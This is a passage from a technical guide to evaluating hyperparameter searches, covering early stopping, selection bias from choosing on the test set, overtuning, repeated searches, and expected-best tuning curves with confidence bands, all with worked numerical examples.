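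Filling in a typical value for a stopped run can be sensible during the search. In *Automated Hyperparameter Optimization Challenge at CIKM 2021 AnalyticCup* (2021), the contestants gave each stopped configuration the median of the observed results so that their search algorithm would not suggest similar configurations again. Those values guide the search and don't belong in a histogram.

To avoid misleading readers, the researcher can instead plot the scores all configurations had when the weak runs were stopped, label them as early scores, and show the final scores separately. To estimate the full distribution of final scores, the researcher can finish a random sample of the stopped runs and give them more weight. If 10 of 60 configurations survive and the researcher finishes 10 of the other 50, each of those 10 counts five times.

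### Checking what the cut costs

Finishing a random sample of the abandoned runs also tests whether the cut was safe. After the single cut at epoch 10, finishing 10 of the 59 abandoned runs adds 4,900 epochs. This brings the total to 5,990, about a fifth of the epochs needed to finish every run.

If six of the 59 abandoned runs would have beaten the leader, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them 69% of the time. If only one would have, the chance is 17%. A sample can therefore reveal that early stopping discarded many better runs, but it can't prove that the best configuration survived. Hyperband's last bracket provides a similar sample without extra computation, because its configurations are chosen at random and all run to completion.

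The finished sample also gives a rank correlation between the scores at the cut and the final scores. Rank the configurations by each score and let d be the difference between a configuration's two ranks. For n configurations without ties,

```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n (n² − 1))
```

A correlation of 1 means that the order never changed, and 0 means that the early ranking was uninformative. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, cite evidence that Hyperband's advantage over random search is smaller when the correlation is low.

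For the eight configurations above, the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 0.81, largely because the worst three configurations were in the right order all along. Among the four that end up best, the correlation is only 0.4, and keeping only the leader at the cut would have selected B instead of A. A write-up should give both correlations for each method. The sample must be random, because a correlation computed only from survivors leaves out the runs that the cut wrongly stopped.

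All the methods need the same stopping rule, applied separately to each method's own trials. Spyra's comparison didn't do this. Even the same rule can lower one method's score more than another's. To check for this, a researcher can take 20 randomly chosen, fully trained runs per method, repeatedly draw 10, apply the rule to their recorded curves, and note how far the remaining run's final score falls below the best of the 10.

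If the average loss is 0.2 points for one method and 1.5 for the other, the cut has shifted the comparison by about 1.3 points in the first method's favor. The shift may be larger, since the actual search chose among more than 10 configurations. A reported one-point lead for the first method would therefore not show that it is better. The researcher should cut later or keep more finalists, for both methods, until the two losses are about equal or much smaller than the reported gap.

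A stopping threshold adjusted this way should be checked on trials not used to adjust it. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026), which studies networks that evolve instead of learning by gradients, set its threshold using an initial group of trials and then tested it on new, independent ones.

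## Picking the best run without inflating its score

The highest score in a hyperparameter search usually overstates that run's true performance. The run came first partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new data. Selection bias is the amount of this overstatement that comes from picking the run for its high score.

### Sixty equally good configurations

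Suppose a search tries 60 configurations, and every one produces a network that would classify 70% of all possible images correctly. A test set of 10,000 images is only a sample of those, so the measured accuracies scatter around 70% with a standard error of

```
√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points
```

About one network in six will score above 70.46% by chance. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 60 scores is on average 2.32 standard errors above the true value. The researcher would report about 71.1%, even though no configuration is better than 70%.

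| Configurations tried | Standard errors above the truth | Selection bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 1.06 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 1.32 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials but quickly as the test set shrinks. With 1,000 test images instead of 10,000, the best score from 60 trials would overstate the true score by 3.4 points.

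These figures are too high for a real search, which scores every network on the same images. If the test set contains unusually many easy images, all 60 scores rise together, without helping one configuration overtake another. This shared error doesn't inflate scores on average, because a test set is as likely to be too hard as too easy. Picking the highest score inflates it only through the images that some networks get right and others get wrong.

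Let d be the share of images that exactly one of two networks classifies correctly. If d is the same for every pair, then

```
selection bias = 2.32 × √(d / (2 × 10,000))
```

Two networks with independent errors would differ on 42% of the images (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which gives the 1.06 points above. But networks trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same hard images. If they differ on 10%, the bias is 0.52 points, and if they differ on 2%, it is 0.23.

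The example also assumes that all the configurations are equally good. If one were five points better than the rest, it would win almost regardless of luck, and its score would have almost no selection bias. The bias depends on how many configurations are close to the top, which may be far fewer than the number tried.

### An AutoML system that chose on the test set

AutoML software chooses a model and its hyperparameters automatically. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited a comparison that had favoured their own AutoML system, Orcetra, a simple random search over standard models, mostly for tabular data. They had run Orcetra against two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets with a nominal budget of 60 seconds each. Orcetra scored best on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties.

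The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while its rivals chose their models using training data and used the test data once. Orcetra also checked the clock only between candidates, so a slow model that started in the 59th second ran until it finished. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The machine was working on four datasets at once, and under that load the rivals tried fewer models while Orcetra took longer.

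A significance test did not reveal either fault. It gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ for Orcetra's wins and losses against FLAML. Such a test measures whether one system wins more often than chance would explain, and a bias present on every dataset also produces those extra wins.

Zhang and Zhao then reran the comparison on a random subset of 143 datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model using validation data, retrained it on all the training data and scored it once on the test data. A separate process enforced the deadline, with a short grace period, and each system had an equal share of the processor. The table gives the percentage of these datasets that each system won.

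| | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 59.4 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Both faults fixed | 34.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 10.5 |

Orcetra still won more often than it lost, 73 datasets to 62 against FLAML and 68 to 62 against AutoGluon, but chance could easily produce margins that small.

To find out how much each fault had contributed, Zhang and Zhao recorded both a validation score and a test score for every candidate in the same searches. On the 104 datasets in this analysis, Orcetra won 37.5% when it chose on test data and 32.7% when it chose on validation data. Choosing on the test set therefore accounts for 4.8 points of the 25-point fall, and they attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time. Both shares are imprecise, because the 4.8 points come from just five datasets and the share for computing time is what remained after subtraction. Even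 so, the peeking mentioned in the paper's title clearly contributed less to the fall than the time overrun did.

They also measured the selection bias in points of accuracy on 58 classification datasets. At several points in each search, they compared the best test score so far with the test score of the candidate that did best on validation data. The average difference was 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80. A common rough bound, the standard error times √(2 ln K) for K candidates, was 1.30 points, about five times the difference measured after 80 candidates.

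Zhang and Zhao attribute the discrepancy mainly to the shared test examples. Part of it comes from the formula, which is too high even for independent errors, giving 1.3 points instead of 1.1 in the example with 60 configurations. Another part comes from measuring the bias against a well-chosen candidate instead of an average one. The bound is still a useful check on a published result because it requires only the accuracy, test set size and number of trials. A lead larger than the bound is unlikely to be selection bias, while a smaller one needs a closer look.

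The average bias of 0.27 points was larger than Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original classification results, which was 0.10 points. The bias also varied widely between datasets. It was zero on two-thirds of them, where selecting on validation data and selecting on test data gave equally good models, but it reached 3.25 points on one.

Zhang and Zhao found a third problem while writing the paper. They had rerun the regression datasets to test a new feature and saved the results next to the old ones. Merging the two sets of files raised Orcetra's share of wins from 57.1% to 61.2%, although the new feature had never produced a winning model. The competing methods had scored worse because the machine was busier during the rerun. Results from different sessions are comparable only if every method ran in each session.

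### When more search makes the choice worse

Choosing a configuration on validation data avoids inflating the test score, but luck still affects the choice. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. After enough trials, a worse configuration that happens to suit the validation examples may replace a good leader. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning.

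```
overtuning = test error of the current leader − lowest test error of any leader so far

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first leader − lowest test error of any leader so far)
```

Suppose the lead changes hands twice in a search.

| | First leader | Second leader | Final leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Test error | 12.2% | 10.2% | 10.7% |

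The overtuning is 10.7 − 10.2 = 0.5 points. The search had gained 2.0 points on the test data and then lost 0.5 of them, so the relative overtuning is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the configuration the search started with.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven large public collections of tuning results. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning had improved the test score by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless values. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. The 10% figure may be too low, because the excluded searches include those in which the first configuration had the best test score of any leader and any later change of leader made the score worse.

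Overtuning was minimal in three of the collections, all neural network searches. In two others it affected more than half of the searches, and more than 15% ended up worse than they started.

The amount of data explains some of this variation. One collection analysed by Schneider and colleagues contained 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. The odds also rose as the search went on, then levelled off.

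The most reliable remedy was to make the validation score less noisy. Five-fold cross-validation trains a configuration five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data, and averages the five scores. This cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter compared with a single validation split. Repeating the procedure five times cut them by almost 40%, but it takes 25 training runs per configuration, which is rarely practical for a large network.

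Other remedies had mixed results:

- Drawing a new validation split for each configuration helped in one setting, with a single split and a particular performance measure, but slightly increased overtuning overall.
- Ending the search early helped a little. It also risks missing better configurations.
- Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, led to overtuning slightly more often than random search did, but the losses were smaller.
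- Reserving extra data for the final choice made results worse in an earlier study they cite, because it left less data for the search.

For large networks, using a bigger validation set is usually the option that takes the least compute. Another option is to retrain the best few configurations with new seeds and choose the one with the best average validation score.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The average cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They argued that low variance in a validation score matters at least as much as a lack of bias. If every configuration's score is two points too low, the best one still ranks first, but random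 errors of two points can easily put a worse one first.

### Does treating every method alike cancel the bias?

Many researchers still choose configurations on the test set, and some defend the practice. In *Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced LEHI, an optimizer related to Adam that replaces the squared gradient with an estimate of curvature. On five of their six tasks, they chose each optimizer's learning rate by its test results. They accepted that this might affect the absolute scores, but argued that "the relative improvements between methods remain valid" because they had tuned every optimizer the same way.

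That is true only if the selection bias is the same for every method.

```
reported gap = true gap + (bias of A − bias of B)
```

The same tuning procedure can bias two methods' best scores by different amounts. Suppose A has 60 configurations with a true accuracy of 70%, while B has one at 70% and 59 at 65%. Both get 60 trials on the same 10,000 test images, and any two of A's networks differ on 10% of the images. A's best score will average 70.5%, because the highest of its 60 scores is usually a lucky one. B's will average 70.0%, because its one good configuration is selected whether or not its score is lucky. The researcher would report an average win of half a point for A, although the two methods' best configurations are equally accurate.

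The biases can also differ when both methods have 60 equally good configurations. If B's networks differ from one another on only 2% of the images, its bias is 0.23 points, compared with 0.52 for A.

The best evidence for the argument comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who found that tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings, though it changed the gaps between models more. On the small language task RTE, the bias ranged from 1.26 points for one model to 2.81 for another. The eight models stayed in the same order, but the leader's advantage over the runner-up shrank from 0.54 points to 0.23. On a grammar task, a model that had been 0.14 points ahead of the next one fell 0.36 points behind it. On CIFAR-10, the biases differed by only 0.1 points, too little to reverse any larger lead.

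*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) similarly reports that all its search methods had slightly better validation results than test results, with a little larger gap for one. The difference was too small to change the main conclusions.

Cawley and Talbot found a case where identical treatment did favour one method. Their benchmark had 13 datasets, most split into training and test data in 100 different ways. Many researchers saved time by tuning on only the first five splits and using the median settings for all 100. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with tuning separately for each split. These are the error rates on a heart-disease dataset, in percent.

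| Tuning | Gaussian process classifier | Kernel ridge regression | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every division | 16.67 | 16.73 | Gaussian process by 0.06 |
| Median settings from five | 16.40 | 15.72 | Kernel ridge by 0.68 |

The shortcut lowered one classifier's error by 0.27 points and the other's by 1.01. It significantly favoured kernel ridge regression on five of the benchmark's 13 datasets. Reuse of test examples was only part of the cause, since taking a median also evens out tuning mistakes. That helps most when a method's tuning is unreliable, so the shortcut understated error most for the methods with the least reliable tuning.

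Schneider and colleagues provide more direct evidence that selection affects algorithms unequally. After the same 500-trial search, the gap between validation and test results was about 0.017 larger for a small neural network than for a linear model, on measures where 0.01 is usually one percentage point. A researcher who reported the winning validation score would hide this difference.

At the learning rates chosen for each optimizer, LEHI beat the better of Adam and AdamW by 0.03 points on MNIST, 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues tried only seven widely spaced learning rates, and few of them scored near the best. If two were equally good and their networks differed on 20% of the test images, the selection bias would be about 0.18 points. If the bias was larger for LEHI than for its rivals, it could easily produce the MNIST lead and perhaps half of each of the other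 two. Even without this bias, three seeds per optimizer are too few to make any of the leads convincing.

The language-model results are stronger because Zhu and colleagues did use validation data for the Penn Treebank collection of text. LEHI's test loss was 3.73, compared with 3.92 for AdamW, and selection on the test set can't explain that gap. Settings they didn't tune could, such as epsilon, which they fixed at 0.01 for LEHI and 10⁻⁷ for Adam and AdamW.

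### Choose, retrain, then test once

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by choosing the configuration on validation data, retraining it with new seeds, and scoring the new networks once on the test set. The validation data often have to come out of the training set. On ImageNet, for example, the official test labels are not public, so researchers usually report results on the official validation set. That set then serves as the test set, so tuning on it means tuning on test data.

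The new seeds matter because the winning run was probably lucky in two ways. Its network suited the validation images, and its seed produced a better network than usual. Suppose again that 60 configurations average 70%, but that each trained network's true accuracy varies with the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The validation and test sets each have 10,000 images, and the choice of images adds noise of 0.22 points, which corresponds to networks that differ on 10% of the images.

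| What the researcher scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The winning run on the validation images | 70.87% |
| The same network on the test images | 70.56% |
| The same configuration with new seeds, on the test images | 70.00% |

Evaluating the winning run on the test images removes only 0.31 points of the inflation. The other 0.56 points are a real advantage of that network that its users keep, but another person who trains the same configuration won't get them. The final average should describe the method, so it should leave out the winning run. Averaging that run with four new ones would leave a fifth of the 0.56 points in the result.

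Scoring a model on the test set only once also means accepting a disappointing result. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out that changing the settings after seeing the final evaluation is a form of tuning. They are especially concerned about preprocessing, the steps that prepare data for the learning algorithm. For instance, people try several ways of handling missing values and don't report it because they don't realise this is a hyperparameter search. The same applies to trying different ways of cropping or rescaling images.

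A new method may have to be compared with a published baseline that was tuned on the test set. If the new method was tuned only on validation data, this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The best solution is to retune the baseline on validation data. If that takes too much compute, Fregonara and colleagues suggest tuning the new method on the test set too and saying so. A lead in that comparison is credible only if it is clearly larger than any plausible difference in how much test-set tuning inflated the two scores.

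### What seed error bars leave out

After choosing a configuration, researchers often train it with five seeds and report the average with an error bar. The error bar shows how much the result would vary if someone retrained that configuration, but not how much it would vary if they repeated the search, which might well produce a different configuration.

Suppose a researcher runs the same 20-trial search five times, with new random configurations each time. They then train the best configuration from each search with five new seeds and average the test accuracies.

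| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the chosen configuration | 92.1 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 |

If single runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, each average has a standard error of 0.09. The five averages have a standard deviation of 0.73, so almost all of their variation comes from the search.

Someone who had run only the second search would report 93.0 ± 0.1. Their lead over a rival method at 92.4 ± 0.1 would look decisive, because it is almost five times its standard error. But if the rival's searches vary as much, the difference between two single searches has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, so a lead of 0.6 is unremarkable.

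The seed error bars are enough to support a claim that one published configuration beats another, but a claim that one method beats another when both get 20 tuning trials requires repeating the search. Cawley and Talbot likewise recommended in 2010 that tuning be treated as part of the learning method and redone in every repetition of an experiment.

Fregonara and colleagues repeated a 30-trial search 30 times for each model. The accuracy of the chosen configuration had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.75 to 2.73 on RTE. They ranked eight models on each benchmark. Between repetitions, an average of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on a paraphrase task. Choosing configurations on the test set instead of the validation set changed the order of fewer pairs, 1.0 and 3.6 respectively. For close results, chance variation between experiments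 therefore affected the ranking more than tuning every model on the test set. Each repetition also used a new split of the data, so the search accounts for only part of this variation.

Repeating a 60-trial search five times takes 300 trials per method. If the trials were independent random draws, the researcher can instead divide the 60 finished trials at random into three groups of 20, choose a winner from each group on validation data, and retrain all three winners with new seeds. This takes only a few extra runs and gives a rough idea of how much the result of a 20-trial search varies. It will probably overstate the variation of the full search, because a larger search usually finds more consistent winners.

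A paper that repeats its search should report the average and spread of the results. Reporting only the best of the five searches would bring back the selection bias, this time from choosing among whole searches instead of single runs.

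## Showing results across all configurations

A search with 60 trials produces 60 scores, but most papers report only the highest. The researcher already has the other 59, and together the scores show how likely someone else is to get a similar result.

Suppose learning rule A scores 90% in 5% of its configurations and 60% in the rest, while learning rule B scores 85% in half of its configurations and 70% in the other half. After 60 random trials of each, A's best run has a 95% chance of scoring 90%, and B's best run almost certainly scores 85%, so a table of best runs would probably show A five points ahead.

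### Histograms and cumulative plots

A histogram shows how many configurations got each score. Rule A would typically have three runs at 90% and 57 at 60%, while rule B would have about 30 runs at each of its two scores. The reader can see that most runs of A fail, that its best result is rare, and that its typical run is much worse than B's.

A cumulative plot presents the same information by showing the share of configurations that reach each score. This makes methods easier to compare, because several curves fit on one pair of axes.

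| Score | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 70% | 5% | 100% |
| At least 85% | 5% | 50% |
| At least 90% | 5% | 0% |

Running more trials improves the best result but does not change the expected cumulative distribution of results. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) shows this with random samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same family of architectures. The larger sample had the lower best error, so someone comparing only the best runs would conclude that it came from a better family.

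Both plots need randomly drawn configurations. An adaptive sampler runs more trials where scores are high, which makes a method look easier to tune than it is. Runs stopped early need a separate plot, as explained earlier.

### How the search range changes the shape

The share of good configurations also depends on the range searched. Suppose a robust method works at any learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and a fragile one works only from 0.0001 to 0.001. The table shows the share of good runs when both methods use the same range, with draws on a logarithmic scale.

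| Learning rates searched | Robust method | Fragile method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.00001 to 0.01 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0% | 50% |

Suppose one method tolerates a hundredfold change in the learning rate and another only a tenfold change. The first method can still look more sensitive if the search range misses most of its good region and covers all of the second's. The 2018 histograms in which target propagation looked most sensitive therefore call for caution, since the published ranges left out some of its best settings. Reporting the width of the good region as well helps, because that width is the same for any range that contains the whole region.

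Omi and colleagues checked whether their search ranges were too narrow by counting trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range. If the ranges had been too narrow, the best trials would have been near an edge more often than all trials. For the median algorithm, the top tenth of trials were near an edge only 0.1 percentage points more often than all trials. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for the algorithm CQL.

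### The expected best of k trials

Someone with ten trials can see which method to use from a tuning curve, but not directly from a cumulative plot. Let F(x) be the share of configurations that score x or less. The best of k independent trials scores x or less only if all k do, which has probability F(x)ᵏ. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this to calculate the expected best of several runs.

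For the two invented rules, the probability that all k trials miss the rule's good region is 0.95ᵏ for A and 0.5ᵏ for B.

```
rule A    expected best = 90 − 30 × 0.95ᵏ
rule B    expected best = 85 − 15 × 0.5ᵏ
```

| Trials | Rule A | Rule B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 77.5 | B by 16.0 |
| 5 | 66.8 | 84.5 | B by 17.7 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 85.0 | B by 13.0 |
| 20 | 79.2 | 85.0 | B by 5.8 |
| 35 | 85.0 | 85.0 | Tie |
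| 60 | 88.6 | 85.0 | A by 3.6 |

The five-point lead in the table of best runs is therefore useful only to readers who can afford more than about 35 trials.

An average can hide how a search usually turns out. At 20 trials, A's expected best score is 79.2%, but no search scores that, because about 64% of searches reach 90% and the rest reach only 60%. A's median best score jumps from 60% to 90% at 14 trials, when the chance of finding the good region passes one half. Someone who wants the better result more often than not should therefore switch to A at 14 trials, but should wait until 35 if the goal is a higher average.

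### Estimating the curve from finished trials

In a real search, F is unknown. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates it from the finished trials, so drawing the curve takes no extra training. If xᵢ is the i-th lowest of the n scores, a share i/n of the trials scored xᵢ or less, which gives the first formula below. This is the average best score among k drawn from the n with replacement, meaning the same trial can come up more than once.

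```
with replacement       Σ xᵢ × [ (i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ ]
without replacement    Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)
```

The second formula comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For xᵢ to be the best of the k, the other k − 1 must come from the i − 1 lower scores, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways.

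Here are the weights for five trials and k = 2.

| Score | 60 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 90 | Expected best of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with replacement | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 82.7 |
| Weight without replacement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 84.2 |

Dodge and colleagues used their curve to compare logistic regression with a convolutional network at classifying the sentiment of sentences, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did after that.

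They also plotted performance against tuning time for three ways of representing words in a classifier. With less than two hours for tuning, simple word vectors were best. Between about six hours and a day, the outputs of an unchanged pretrained language model were better, and with ten days, fine-tuning that model was better. An earlier paper had recommended leaving the model unchanged, but these curves support that only for the middle range of tuning times.

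A tuning curve of validation scores includes selection bias. To remove it, a researcher can sort the trials by validation score as before but put each trial's test score in the sum. The curve then shows how well the chosen configuration does on new data. This is safe as long as nobody uses those test scores to choose anything.

### The dispute over the first formula

Tang and colleagues proved that the formula with replacement gives values that are too low on average whenever k is above 1, because the k draws can repeat a trial. In simulations based on real results from two document classifiers, this bias changed which one appeared better. With 25 trials of each, the average estimated curve put the simpler network ahead of an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually better there.

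*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), a reply from the inventors of the first formula, accepted that the formula is biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from one search to the next. In their simulation, the biased formula's estimates were closer to the true value on average. The paper also compared a convolutional network with a simpler model, using 15 to 30 trials of each, and found that using the unbiased formula led to choosing the wrong model more often. It recommended keeping the original formula.

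Rule A shows both effects. Suppose many researchers each run 20 trials of it and estimate its curve.

| | With replacement | Without replacement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for 5 trials | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Average estimate for 20 trials | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Typical error for 20 trials (root mean square) | 12.2 | 14.4 | |

At 20 trials, the first formula is 4.8 points too low on average but still has the smaller typical error. When k equals n, the second formula gives all the weight to the highest score, so it returns the best-run result.

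The first formula has a smaller typical error, but it favours methods that are easy to tune. Its bias for rule B at 20 trials is practically zero because B's good runs are common. The simplest remedy is to run many more trials than the largest budget on the plot. With 20 trials, the two formulas differ by only 0.6 points on average at a budget of five.

### Confidence bands

Readers can't tell from either formula when there are too few trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials per classifier from the data behind Tang and colleagues' experiment, and the results depended more on the sample than on the formula. In the first sample, the LSTM took the lead after 20 trials under the biased formula and after 13 under the unbiased one. In the second sample, it never took the lead under either formula.

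The bootstrap, a common way to measure this uncertainty, repeatedly redraws scores from the finished trials and records how much the estimate varies. It fails for tuning curves because a redrawn sample cannot contain a score above the highest one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 finished trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once the tuning budget reached 20 trials.

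Lourie and colleagues instead start with the uncertainty about F. If scores vary continuously, the share of configurations that score below the i-th lowest of n scores follows a known distribution, whatever the method or task. They use this distribution to put a band around F, then raise the band's edges to the k-th power and read off the median best score. An 80% confidence band contains the entire true median curve in 80% of experiments.

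They prefer the median to the mean partly because the mean can depend on scores too rare to appear in the sample. If scores have no upper limit, no finite number of trials can give an upper bound on the mean without assumptions about the distribution of scores.

The upper edge is the hard part. The chance that all n trials score below the true median best of k trials is

```
0.5^(n/k)
```

When n = k, half of all searches never produce a score as high as the one being estimated. Lourie and colleagues found that an 80% band has a useful upper edge for the first k trials if n is about 6.25 × k. At that ratio, only 1.3% of searches never produce a score that high.

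| Budget the band should cover | Trials needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 63 |
| 35 | 219 |
| 60 | 375 |

These numbers give the range over which the band has an upper edge, not how narrow it is. Methods that are easy to tune have narrower bands, and a modest search can be enough to distinguish two methods that perform very differently. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the language model DeBERTa on a sentence-comparison task, with 48 trials each. They consider the evidence strong when the two bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, and the newer version met this standard. They consider it fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and weak if only one does. They call the scheme tentative.

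The bands are valid only if the trials are drawn independently from a fixed search distribution, so they don't apply to adaptive searches. Lourie and colleagues note that Hyperband can meet this requirement if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds in advance. The bands also can't correct for an unfair search space, since any method tunes faster if its space is small enough.

The ranking of algorithms can keep changing after their scores have levelled off. Omi and colleagues ran about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, then checked how small a search could be and still give the same results. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, most of the improvement in score came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On Atari games, where the actions are discrete, the ranking settled within about 10 to 25 trials while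 the scores kept rising.

### Extrapolating with a noisy quadratic

Running 375 trials per method is impossible for most large networks. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) reports a regularity that lets researchers learn more from a small number of trials. Near the best configuration, the average loss is roughly a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, which gives the score distribution a simple form.

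```
average loss near the optimum       y ≈ α + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)
share of configurations at or
below average loss y                F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)
observed loss                       average loss + normal noise of size σ
```

H is a matrix of curvatures. The configurations with an average loss below y fill an ellipsoid around x\*. Its width in each direction grows with the square root of y − α, so in γ dimensions its volume grows as (y − α) to the power γ/2. The probability that random search lands in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume.

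The distribution has four parameters. The parameter α is the best attainable average loss, and σ is the variation between random seeds. The parameter γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be smaller than the number searched because some hardly affect the loss. The last parameter, β, is the loss at which the formula would reach 100%, so it reflects how tightly the losses cluster near the best one.

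The parameter γ determines how quickly random search improves. Without noise, halving the distance to the best loss takes 2^(γ/2) times as many trials. That is twice as many if two hyperparameters matter and eight times as many if six do.

Separating α from σ also helps with selection bias. As a search continues, lucky seeds can push the lowest observed loss below α, even though no configuration can average less than α. The fitted value of α is therefore a fairer estimate of what a method can achieve than the loss of its best run.

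Lourie and colleagues tested the form on three tasks with 1,024 random configurations each. They trained a 33-million-parameter language model, trained an image classifier on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the newer DeBERTa. In all three, the fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence band. The form applied to the best 44% of configurations for the language model, 57% for DeBERTa and 34% for the image classifier, so it covered nearly the whole tuning curve after the first one or two trials.

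They also tested the assumption about noise by retraining eight image-classifier configurations, ranging from the worst to the best, 128 times each. The error rates were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configurations. Their standard deviation was larger for the worst configurations, but as the configurations improved, it settled at about 0.12 percentage points well before the region where the quadratic form applied.

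Finally, they took 48 trials from each task and tried to recover the rest of the curve. Lower scores are better on these tasks, so the lower edge of the confidence band is the harder one to find. Confidence bands that assume no particular shape had no useful lower edge past eight trials. The bands based on the noisy quadratic continued past 48 trials, and they contained the true curve wherever the other bands did.

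The extra reach depends on several choices and assumptions:

- The researcher decides by eye where the quadratic region starts.
- The search space must contain the optimum.
- The fitted curve itself was little better than the simpler estimate when the 48 trials were unrepresentative. The improvement was mainly in the bands.
- The trials must include some from the region around the optimum. In 48 trials of rule A, there is a 9% chance that none scores above 60%, and no fitted curve could then predict the 90% region.

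All three tests used backpropagation, so it is unknown whether the form holds for other learning rules. A researcher could check with a few hundred trials on a small network.

The same flatness near the optimum helps with simple learning-rate sweeps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fits a parabola to loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate. When the fit used only three of the eight tested rates, the estimated best learning rate differed from that of the full fit by 3.7% to 8.1%, but the estimated best loss differed by only 0.03% to 0.14%. By the conversion given earlier for language models, 0.14% of loss corresponds to about 3% of compute. That is accurate enough for most comparisons if the parabola fits well.

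### Measuring sensitivity to the learning rate

Some papers reduce the whole distribution to one number. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) defines learning-rate sensitivity as the deviation from the best loss over a sweep that spans a factor of 1,000. This measure is known to stop being meaningful if a change to the method also changes what the learning rate does. That can easily happen with a new learning rule whose error signals differ in size from backpropagation's, because a fixed sweep may then be badly centred for it.

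*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) divides by the width of the sweep to make different sweeps comparable.

```
sensitivity = (average loss − lowest loss) / ln(highest rate / lowest rate)
```

This removes only part of the dependence on the range. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the logarithmic distance from the best learning rate. Doubling the logarithmic width of a centred sweep makes the average excess loss four times as large, so the sensitivity still doubles after the division. Starting a sweep at the best rate instead of centring it there, with the width unchanged, makes the sensitivity four times as large. Two methods with identical curves could therefore get very different values if their sweeps differ.

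### One setting for every environment

In reinforcement learning, people often want an algorithm that works in many environments without retuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the performance lost by using one configuration in every environment instead of tuning for each one.

```
sensitivity = average of the best score in each environment
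              − best average score of any single configuration
```

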